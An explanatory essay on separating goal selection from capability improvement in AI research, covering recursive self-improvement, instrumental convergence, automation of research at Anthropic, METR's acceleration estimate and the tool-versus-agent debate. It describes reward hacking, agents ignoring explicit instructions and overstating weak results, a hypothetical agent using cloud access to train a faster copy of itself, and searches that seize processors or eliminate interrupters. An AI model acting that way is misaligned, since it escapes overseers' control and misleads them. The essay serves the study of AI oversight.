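# Separating goal selection from capability improvement in AI systems

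## What would be separated, and why

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of creating AI systems, which includes writing training code, preparing data, running experiments, and deciding which results to build on. People did all of this work for most of the field's history, but AI systems now do a growing share. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. Salvaggio (2026) repeats this figure in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but doubts that such systems will soon improve themselves unaided.

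An AI system that does AI research may combine two easily confused abilities. Capability improvement means making an AI system, or a successor that it wholly or partly builds, able to do more. Goal selection means deciding which objective to pursue, rather than how to achieve one that somebody has already set. Human researchers do both, often within the same hour. Whether engineers can separate the two abilities in machines depends on two open questions: whether systems can improve AI without open-ended goals of their own, and whether systems that do pursue goals can be kept from improving themselves.

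### Tools, agents and goals

A tool, such as a route planner, computes and reports answers and leaves people to act on them. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal, as a self-driving car does. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that an artificial agent has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and behaves in whatever ways it believes will best achieve those goals. Goal-directedness is the extent to which the pursuit of some outcome, across changing circumstances, explains what a system does. A delivery robot that finds another route when someone closes a corridor is more goal-directed than one that stops.

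*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines a goal as a state of affairs that an agent is to bring about in its environment. Whether a goal has an end matters a great deal. A bounded task, such as making a program a fifth faster by Friday on at most eight processors, has a stated result, a time limit and a resource limit, after which the system stops. An open-ended goal, such as "keep making our models better", has no built-in stopping point, deadline or limit on resources.

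Most of the agents in question consist of a language model inside a scaffold. The model turns input text into output text. The scaffold is an ordinary program that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It runs the command the model has written, returns the result and prompts the model for the next one. Developers shape the model partly by reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. The reward has to come from some measure, and measures are imperfect. Reward hacking is scoring well on the measure without doing what its designers meant it to capture. For example, if the reward depends on how soon a training program finishes, a system could earn it by skipping half the data.

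### Four levels of choice

Suppose an engineer wants a training program to run faster. How much the AI system decides depends on how the engineer asks.

1. *The means to a given end.* The engineer has already found the slow function and asks for a quicker version. The system chooses the lines of code.
2. *The intermediate steps.* The engineer asks only that the program run a fifth faster with the same results. The system decides to time each part, finds that the processors sit idle waiting for data, rewrites the data loader and runs the tests.
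3. *The problem to work on.* The engineer asks for better training, or just leaves the system alone with the code. Now the system decides that speed is worth pursuing at all, ahead of, say, removing duplicate examples from the data.
4. *The standard for judging results.* The program is a third faster and the model it trains is slightly less accurate. The system decides whether that is a success.

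*Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides terms for the distinction between the first pair and the second. Agency is the capacity to carry out plans for a given goal, and autonomy is the capacity to form the goals. Its levels of coding systems, modelled on those for self-driving cars, start with auto-complete and rise to agents that turn "add a caching layer" into a detailed plan of code changes. At the next level, a system receives a mandate such as "ensure the reliability of the payment service" and works out which technical goals follow from it. Even at the highest level, the system starts from a mandate. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) goes further, and its last two levels of goal formation are a system that generates long-term objectives without any prompt and one that defines its own core purpose and overrides assigned tasks that conflict with it.

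Other writers use the word "autonomy" differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses it to mean how far an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) ties it to acting without outside direction or control. An agent that spends a week alone on the data loader is highly autonomous by the first of these definitions but hardly autonomous in the goal-forming sense, because someone else picked the goal. Hassan and colleagues also depart from the goal-forming sense later in their paper, where autonomy includes forming the plan, which is only a choice of steps. So a reader who learns only that a system is "autonomous" still knows very little about who chooses its goals.

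The distinction is old. Luck and d'Inverno count even a coffee cup as an agent while it holds someone's coffee, because it serves the drinker's goal. An autonomous agent also has motivations, from which it generates goals. Greed, for example, is a motivation that might produce the goal of robbing a bank. They introduced motivations to avoid an infinite regress, since agents can't all get their goals from other agents and at least one must generate its own. In AI R&D, the hope behind the separation is that the goals originate with a person.

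Choosing goals is harder to separate from choosing steps than a numbered list suggests. Every intermediate step is itself a small goal, and a system with no say over the problem might still choose to acquire more processors as a step. Low-level choices can also change the standard for success. If a system skips half the data, it changes what "faster" means, though nobody gave it that choice.

Current agents seem much better at choosing means and steps than at other kinds of decisions. Salvaggio describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers and had the papers' human authors grade the results. The agents handled the engineering but failed at choosing candidate hypotheses and deciding what evidence would settle the question. This lack of skill offers only limited reassurance about goals, because a system can be poor at picking research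 problems and still pursue a bad objective with some persistence.

### Why the combination worries people

The argument about capability came first. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

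Salvaggio's quotation stops there. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, also quotes the next sentence, in which Good calls the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Nothing before that proviso requires the machine to have goals of its own, because it could design its successor at somebody's request. Only the word "docile" concerns the machine's goals, and the passage gives no reason to expect docility.

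The modern name for Good's loop is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain makes the next one easier to get. Let A stand for capability. If A grows in proportion to itself, so that dA/dt = kA, growth is exponential, which is fast but has a fixed doubling time. If each gain also speeds up the research, so that for instance dA/dt = kA², the solution is A(t) = A₀/(1 − kA₀t), which reaches infinity at the finite time t = 1/(kA₀). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses such hyperbolic growth and points out that in finite systems, frictions typically bend the curve into an S long before then. It also counts some weak loops as already running, including programs that search for better network designs and programs that tune training settings. It leaves open whether the strong version will ever run. That version may stall, partly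 because good ways of testing the results may not keep pace.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave a reason to expect trouble from an AI system's goals. He argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves, whatever the goal, unless designers explicitly counteract the tendency. An instrumental goal is one that an agent adopts because it helps to reach another. Some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave this general claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. His list of these instrumental goals includes greater intelligence, more efficient algorithms and more resources.

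Luck and d'Inverno's paper describes a robot that fits tyres to cars. It recharges its batteries because its makers gave it a separate motivation, called hunger. On Omohundro's and Bostrom's account, the makers don't need to add this motivation. A robot whose only goal is fitting tyres already has a reason to recharge, since it can't fit them with a flat battery. By the same reasoning, it has some reason to become better at fitting them.

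The strength of an agent's reason to improve itself depends on how long its job lasts. Suppose an agent can spend c days improving itself and will afterwards work faster by a fraction g. Improving first saves time only if the job would otherwise have taken more than c(1 + g)/g days. If one day of improvement yields a 10% gain, the threshold is eleven days, so an agent with a two-day task would finish later by improving first. If the goal never ends, any lasting gain eventually saves more time than it took to achieve.

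Bostrom's own caveats fit this arithmetic. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need of its own intelligence, and if intelligence uses a lot of resources, an agent may prefer less of it. The sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain once it has settled on a rock. Bostrom thinks self-improvement becomes enormously valuable in one special case, when an agent's goals have few limits and it could reach superintelligence before any rival.

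A stated result is not enough to bound a goal, however. Bostrom imagines an agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if checking has no downside for the agent and no other action has a higher expected value, it keeps checking and acquiring resources for more checks. This is why the definition of a bounded task includes limits on time and resources.

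Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the leading informal argument for the convergence thesis nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking, such as those of Alexander Turner and colleagues from 2021, establish a version strong enough to show that artificial agents would disempower humanity. The claim that power would be useful for most goals is indeed much weaker than the claim that most agents would seize it at our expense. Similarly, an agent can have a reason to improve itself but better reasons not to.

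But the case for separation can rest on a weaker claim than the one Thorstad disputes. It needs only the premise that an open-ended goal gives a system some incentive to improve itself if it is able to. Systems are beginning to gain that ability. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) observes that language models' capacity for self-evaluation has made self-improvement increasingly feasible.

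### The two separations

Under the first separation, research systems have no open-ended goals. They may be extremely good at AI R&D, but people choose each problem, set the standard for the result, and assign the work as a question to answer or a bounded task. The second separation denies goal-directed agents the means to improve themselves. Such an agent might run a payment service for years, but it could not train models, rewrite its own scaffold or rent processors to improve itself.

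| | No open-ended goal | Open-ended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Does no AI R&D | A program that identifies animal species in photographs | An agent with a standing order to keep a payment service reliable |
| Does AI R&D | A program that tries out training settings until its budget runs out | A hypothetical agent told to keep improving its maker's models, with no deadline or budget |

Both separations are meant to keep the bottom right cell empty, and either can fail while the other holds. A laboratory might lock every customer's agent out of its training systems but find that reinforcement learning has made its own research system pursue high scores well beyond its assigned task. Or its research systems might stay within their tasks while the payment agent uses its password to a cloud account to train a faster copy of its own model, because a faster model handles outages better.

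The second separation is also harder to draw than it looks in the table. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI systems can improve not only through better code and designs but also through reusable data, such as tools, notes and worked solutions, and through division of labour among many agents. An agent with no access to its own weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output) can still become more capable by building up a library of solved problems. Systems can also combine across cells. If the payment agent may send requests to a research system that has no goals of its own, each is in a permitted cell, but together they amount to an agent with an open-ended goal and the means to improve itself.

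## Where goals are chosen in an automated research loop

AI R&D runs in a cycle, and either a person or an AI system can do any of the steps. The first steps are to pick a problem, such as reducing arithmetic mistakes in small language models, set a measure of success, propose experiments, and write and run the code. The remaining steps are to judge the results, decide what to do next, allocate computing power, and pass whatever helped on to the next model.

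| Step | In the example | Who mostly decides in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a problem | Work on arithmetic, and leave slow training for later | People |
| Fix a measure | Accuracy on 1,000 unseen sums, at the same training cost | People |
| Propose experiments | Add worked solutions to the training data | People and models |
| Write the code | A program that generates the solutions | Models, with people directing and reviewing |
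| Run it | Start the training, and restart it after a crash | Models, within limits that people set |
| Judge the results | Decide whether two extra points of accuracy are a real gain | Models where there is a score, people where there is none |
| Choose the next step | Try longer solutions, or give up on the idea | People and models |
| Allocate computing power | Give the project 500 processors instead of 50 | People, as far as outsiders can tell |
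| Pass the gain on | Put the worked solutions into the next model's training data | People, with help from models |

Models decide the most in the middle of the research cycle and the least at its start and end. Much of the evidence concerns Anthropic, and the main source is the company's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, which describes how far Claude has taken over its research and engineering. Anthropic sells Claude, so it benefits from impressive figures, though it also lists many of their weaknesses.

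### Writing and running the code

Claude's share of merged code rose from a few percent before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025 to above 80% in May 2026. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this increase almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity.

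An incident from the essay gives a better idea of who decided what the code was for, which these figures don't show. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, tried one environment setting at a time, found the debugging flag that triggered the crash, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. The engineer chose the problem and Claude chose the steps of the investigation, though nobody had to tell it that training jobs should not crash.

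On tasks this open-ended, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another Claude model graded the sessions and counted one as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction.

Anthropic runs a cleaner test on every model it releases. The model receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to cut the program's running time as far as it can, without failing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that real training runs would speed up far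 less. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all took the same test.

People had fixed the goal and the measure before any model saw the code, so the test involved no goal selection. That makes it useful evidence for the first of the two separations, because a system still went from somewhat useful to far better than a skilled person at one kind of capability improvement.

### Proposing experiments and choosing the next step

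Anthropic gave its agents more room in a project that it published in April 2026. The question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap between them that a method recovered:

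share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half of the gap.

People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment. They proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with other agents working in parallel and tried again. The agents recovered 97% of the gap over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing power, while two human researchers recovered about 23% in about a week.

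The comparison somewhat favors the agents, since two people working an ordinary week put in about a tenth of those 800 hours. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys, possibly because the agents had found methods that suited this particular setup and score. That is always a danger when a search runs for hundreds of hours against one number. Still, the agents clearly chose the intermediate steps, and chose them well by the standard they were working to.

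Most research decisions are small, such as what to look at next when a training run keeps crashing or a model scores badly on a benchmark. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 at which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

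With 129 cases, each of these percentages has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The bigger problem is that Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. When it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. As a rough estimate, a model that wins 64% of the first kind of comparison and 20% of the second would match the researcher overall only if about two thirds of all decisions were of the first kind, and researchers at Anthropic presumably don't go wrong that often. Nobody carried out the model's suggestions, so whether they would have worked is also unknown.

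### Judging results without a score

The agents in the supervision project could measure their progress with a number. Much research has no such measure, and the experiment with unpublished papers that Salvaggio describes tested this situation. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two papers and asked it to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 in credits for calling the model, further credits for processors, a virtual machine and access to the open web. It could not look up the original findings because they were not yet public. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same question and knew what a good answer required. They graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

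Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all of the engineering and understood the questions, and the directions they first proposed closely resembled those of the original papers. But they then tested their hypotheses on small datasets that they had assembled by hand or made up, and they presented the negative results as findings even though these were too weak to support any conclusion. Both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that.

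The researchers had told the agents to send drafts to AI reviewers, which never accepted one in dozens of rounds of revision. The AI reviewers raised many of the same complaints as the human reviewers later did, but the agents responded by adding caveats and carrying on. A model could therefore judge that the work fell short of a standard, but the model doing the work could not turn that judgment into a decision to start again.

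A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, produced nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems but consider the papers so poor that neither could explain the result.

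Companies have released stronger models since. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch's tasks differ from training a frontier model, but the result makes it hard to attribute the earlier failures to outdated models alone.

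Anthropic already has models do a good deal of judging. A Claude model graded the coding sessions, and another compared the next steps. An automated Claude reviewer also reads every proposed change to the company's code before it can merge. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on its chat service and found that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. In these cases people wrote the standard and a model applied it. Applying a standard is a narrower job than deciding what counts as a success, but the difference can be small in practice, because a grader that has to decide whether an agent "clearly" succeeded is setting part of the standard itself.

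### Picking the problem and the measure

Anthropic says that large performance gaps remain in Claude's judgement in choosing goals, in engineering as well as research. It gives no number for these gaps, although it has numbers for nearly everything else. The claim seems to rest on what its staff see day to day. One employee said that people currently have the ideas, while models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before.

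Anthropic compares Claude's progress to a career. A new engineer is told to fix a broken export button. A more experienced one is given a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and designs the investigation. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude has become good at the first two kinds of work, which involve choosing the means and choosing the steps. The third involves choosing the problem itself.

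Choosing how to measure success belongs with choosing goals in the research cycle. In the speed test and the supervision project, people decided what would count as success before the agents started. If the agents in the supervision project had written their own rubric, a recovery of 97% would have been weak evidence of success.

A natural objection to all of Anthropic's figures is that the work left to people matters most, and that Claude is only a capable assistant if it can't do that work. Anthropic answers that AI rarely advances through sudden insight. Ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is now very good at that kind of work. So even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, each person who chooses them can steer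 much more research than before.

This answer seems right about speed, but Anthropic doesn't dwell on what it implies for control. If one researcher steers ten times as much work, each piece gets about a tenth as much of that person's attention. Anthropic also reports a rapid increase in new ideas, tools and simulations since its staff began working with highly capable models, far more than it can pursue. When models help produce the ideas, people may still make the final choice of problem, but from a list that models largely wrote, which gives the models considerable influence over the goal.

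### Computing power and the next model

The last two steps determine how quickly the cycle repeats, and outsiders know less about them than about the others. The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

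METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single scale. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4.

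METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". If METR is right, AI can roughly double the pace of capability improvement while people still lead the central parts of the work, so a company can get a large acceleration without research systems that have goals of their own.

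Readers have to take the report's central judgement partly on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how much can depend on what a company keeps private. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, it put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

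Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can argue that Mythos brought a single jump and that the underlying pace has not changed. That argument no longer fits the data when unreleased internal models are included.

Commentators disagree about what a doubling implies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Capability is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, labour has to speed up by the square of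 the acceleration in efficiency. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra squares a range of 2 to 3 to get 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to about 10 because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at around 12.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that AI deserves so much of the credit. Tadepalli uses a model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

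software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for research. Suppose AI makes labour K times as productive. The company then has a strong incentive to provide K times as much computing power for experiments, since the extra ideas are worth little until somebody tests them. Progress speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which is simply K. Labour supplies 55% of this on a logarithmic scale and computing power the other 45%, so METR's 80% for AI falls to 0.80 × 0.55, or 44%.

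The same model shows how much Cotra's estimate depends on the assumption about computing power. If the computing power for research is fixed, labour has to become about 5.3 times as productive to speed up software progress 2.5-fold. If computing power grows in step with labour, it only has to become 2.5 times as productive. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause of the acceleration, but that is separate from the computing power a company uses for experiments.

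Tadepalli's argument assumes that the price of extra computing power stays roughly constant, which is doubtful when the company has to buy scarce chips or take them from paying customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary by a Claude model, reports that, by Tadepalli's own figure, AI would get back to an 80% share only if the marginal cost of computing power rose about 2.5 times with every doubling. A smaller rise would leave AI somewhere between the two shares. METR's 80% was itself a tentative guess, so the disagreement is less sharp than it appears from the numbers.

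Tadepalli's point suggests that allocating computing power is an important part of choosing goals, and people still seem to control that allocation. An idea can't be pursued without processors, whoever proposed it. In the experiments described above, people set the agents' budgets and the agents decided how to spend them. It is much harder to see how a company divides computing power between projects. Anthropic and METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic has since proposed that the public should be able to follow how companies allocate computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists this with two other measures, the share of AI R&D that AI performs and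 how well people oversee the agents that perform it.

Models already help with the step that passes gains on to a successor. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Post-training is the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text, so it can affect the successor's goals as well as its abilities. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page system card, which describes the models and their safety tests, doesn't mention this contribution. Without such details, people outside OpenAI can't tell whether Sol only carried out a training procedure or also helped design it.

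### Kept by rule or by default

People still choose the problem and set most of the standard for judging results. They share the intermediate steps with models and largely let models choose the methods. People appear to keep the first two roles mostly because models are too weak to take them over.

Anthropic says people have an advantage "for now" in research taste, which includes knowing which problems matter and which results to trust. It suggests that AI systems may eventually acquire taste, as they have other abilities they once lacked. In the future it considers most likely, people continue to set research directions and judge results. In another, AI systems build their own successors, and people move mainly to oversight and verification. These are forecasts, and Anthropic's essay contains no rule that reserves the choice of problems for people. The company's formal threshold for dramatic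 acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has already crossed, depends on the speed of progress and whether AI is the cause, not on who picks the problems.

The company's history suggests the same. In 2023 its staff copied code snippets from a chatbot. By 2025 agents were editing whole files, and by mid-2026 they were running code and delegating hours of work to other agents. Staff handed over each kind of work as the models became good enough at it. Unless something intervenes, they will probably hand over the choice of problems too, perhaps without anyone deciding to. A researcher who finds that Claude's suggestions for next week's work are usually good will start accepting them.

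Some of the limits in these experiments were rules that would have held even for a more capable agent. Being more capable wouldn't have let the agents in the speed test change the correctness checks, at least if the checks worked as intended. Other limits were only instructions, and Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents often ignored those. The agents broke explicit instructions about how long to spend on exploration, how often to ask for reviews and how long the paper could be. They seem to have drifted over a long task, with no sign of a rival goal. They stopped with hours left and more than half of their $3,000 unspent, even though the researchers had encouraged them to use the rest. They behaved very differently from the agent that acquires ever more resources to count its paperclips again. But because the agents never reached the $3,000 limit, the experiment doesn't show how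 well it would have worked on an agent that tried to spend more.

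## Research by tools and services without goals of their own

People still choose the goals in AI research mostly because models are not yet good at choosing them. This arrangement would be more durable if the research system had no goals of its own, however capable it became. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky argued that very powerful AI could work like a route planner. In 2019, Eric Drexler argued that a large collection of task-focused services could do what people want from a superintelligent agent, including AI research.

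### A planner that only reports

Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. He assessed the Singularity Institute, which worked on making future AI "friendly". His second objection, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), was that the Institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

On Karnofsky's account, tools and agents begin with the same calculation. From a fixed set of data D, they work out which action A would maximise some parameter P. A tool then shows the user the result, including A's likely consequences and other actions that score well, while an agent carries out A. If the calculation is a separate step in the code, programmers can choose which second step to attach to it, and Karnofsky thought that most or all modern software allowed this.

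His example was Google Maps. Suppose a driver wants to cross town. The program scores possible routes on distance and likely traffic, finds one that takes 30 minutes and another that takes 35, and displays the faster one. The driver hates motorways, so she changes a setting and gets the 35-minute route. The program may be wrong about the traffic, but it doesn't score routes on whether she will follow its advice, so nothing in the calculation favours tricking her onto the motorway. (Yoshua Bengio's later Scientist AI proposal aims for a similar indifference through training.) A self-driving car could run the same calculation and then drive the route itself.

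Karnofsky's tool has no goal, which makes it different from an agent locked in a box, an idea the Institute had already discussed. A boxed agent still has a goal, and its keepers have to stop it from pursuing that goal in ways they don't like.

He had already reduced the idea to a few lines of code in an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who was sympathetic to the Institute. In the sketch that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed, the program turns the user's request into a scoring function U. It then uses a prediction function f to estimate the outcome of every possible action a, and selects

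a* = the action a with the highest U(f(a, D))

The final line of the program is "report a*". Change it to "execute a*" and the program is an agent.

In AI research, a might be a change to the training data, such as adding worked solutions, and U might be the trained model's accuracy on unseen sums. The tool would rank the changes and a researcher would decide which to try. But nobody can reliably predict what such a change will do without training a model, so a research tool needs experiments. Karnofsky answered that the tool could report which data it lacked and why they would help, and people could then let it skip their review for kinds of data collection that had proved safe. This concession matters much more in research than in route planning, because research consists largely of collecting data. Each review that people drop moves the tool closer to an agent that runs its own experiments.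 The essay *Tools versus agents* concludes that tools seem very effective for finding routes but that agents are much more useful for plans involving research and experiments.

Karnofsky also denied that self-improvement requires an agent. A tool could improve itself as a bounded task, continuing for a set number of rounds or until it reached a set level of intelligence, then stopping and yielding a new tool.

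### How much the last step matters

Tallinn objected that very little code separates a tool from an agent. Anyone could write a "master" program that queries the tool for the best next action, carries it out and repeats. In his example, the program keeps requesting the data to send over the internet to remove oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky conceded that such a loop would probably work, and that a powerful tool would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands. He thought the remedy was security against reckless people rather than a theory of friendly goals. The scaffolds that now turn language models into agents work much like Tallinn's loop.

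Tallinn and Karnofsky disagreed about what a tool's owner would do first. Tallinn expected the owner to ask for improvements to the tool's own code. Karnofsky thought a tool could probably design superweapons and cure every disease before it could improve its own method of prediction. He reasoned that evolution had shaped the human method through millions of years of trial and error, which a program couldn't repeat. Tallinn has been closer to the truth so far, since METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI and most diseases remain uncured.

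Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, replied to Karnofsky later in 2012. He argued that nearly all the difficulty lay inside the short program's functions. Its loop runs through every possible action, which is infeasible for an open-ended problem. Even Google Maps doesn't examine every route. A practical program has to search selectively, so its answer depends on how it searches for actions as well as how it scores them.

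He used the Rubik's cube to show how much a search might involve. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They couldn't do this by unaided thought, so they had to study the structure of the puzzle and invent a new algorithm. A tool that outdid them would also have to do original research and write code to find its answer, rather than just score a list of routes.

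Yudkowsky thought the reporting step was hard too. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, the user may be unable to check the prediction. Programmers might therefore reward the tool for convincing or understandable answers, but then its score depends partly on the user's reaction. Yudkowsky repeated a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain, and the patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

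Whether this can happen depends on what the program searches through. *Superintelligence 16*, a set of notes for a 2014 online reading group, distinguishes between searching for the plan that would produce the most paperclips if somebody carried it out and searching for the words that would lead to the most paperclips once somebody had read them. Only the search for words rewards persuasion. A search for plans ranks an effective plan above a more persuasive but less effective one, even if the effective plan sounds so bad that nobody would follow it. Designers can therefore remove the incentive to manipulate, although users may still overlook a harmful side effect in an honest plan. Some bias may also remain. *Tools versus agents* observes that a plan will often work better with the AI overseeing it, so plans that bring people back for more advice will tend to rank higher.

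In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, Yudkowsky wrote that an advanced tool that goes wrong is mostly indistinguishable from an agent that goes wrong, though he allowed that tools might be somewhat safer. His examples show that removing the "execute" line leaves most of the hard safety problems in place, but not that it makes no difference. If a tool recommends a terrible experiment, the researcher can turn it down and lose only ten minutes.

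Yudkowsky had a stronger argument about ordinary software, which Karnofsky had used as evidence that tools are the natural form for AI. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without waiting for anyone's approval, but people notice the programs that ask for approval and forget about the rest.

### Trouble inside the search

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses tools alongside oracles, systems that only answer questions. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, an oracle may be an agent with a carefully limited goal. Bostrom suggested giving it one question, a stored copy of the internet and a fixed number of computational steps, and having it terminate as soon as it answered. People would reset the machine before asking another question. An oracle built this way couldn't benefit from steering people towards easier questions.

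He also pointed out that people can use answers from an oracle they don't trust, as long as the answers are easier to check than to find. Checking a mathematical proof can be mechanical. Some AI research is similar, since anyone can time a training program that is supposed to be faster and compare its results with the original's. A proposal about which problem to work on next has no comparable test.

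Bostrom saw two ways a tool with very powerful search could cause harm. First, it might find a solution that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended, and a person who carried it out would get the same bad result as if the machine had acted. Second, it might cause harm during the search. A sophisticated program would plan its own work, including what to explore first and how to use its processors, and the best plan it found might begin with acquiring more processors and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it.

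Bostrom gave an example to show that even simple searches produce strange results. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which varies candidate designs and keeps the better ones, to design an oscillator without a capacitor, a part that had seemed indispensable. The winning circuit used the tracks on its board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers, which it then amplified.

The oscillator supports his worry about unintended solutions much better than his worry about the search. The algorithm exploited everything within its reach, but it had no way to change how it ran. A tool can seize processors only if something carries out its plan, and a designer can give the search a fixed budget with no way to exceed it. Research tools are again harder to restrict this way, because a system that schedules its own experiments needs some way to obtain processors, even if a person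 approves each request.

Bostrom concluded that it may be better to build agents on purpose than to let agent-like behaviour emerge by accident. A well-designed agent would keep its values separate from its beliefs, in a known place where people could inspect them. Developers of today's language models can write down the values they want, but the models have no separate place for values because what they learn is spread across billions of weights.

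### Drexler's services

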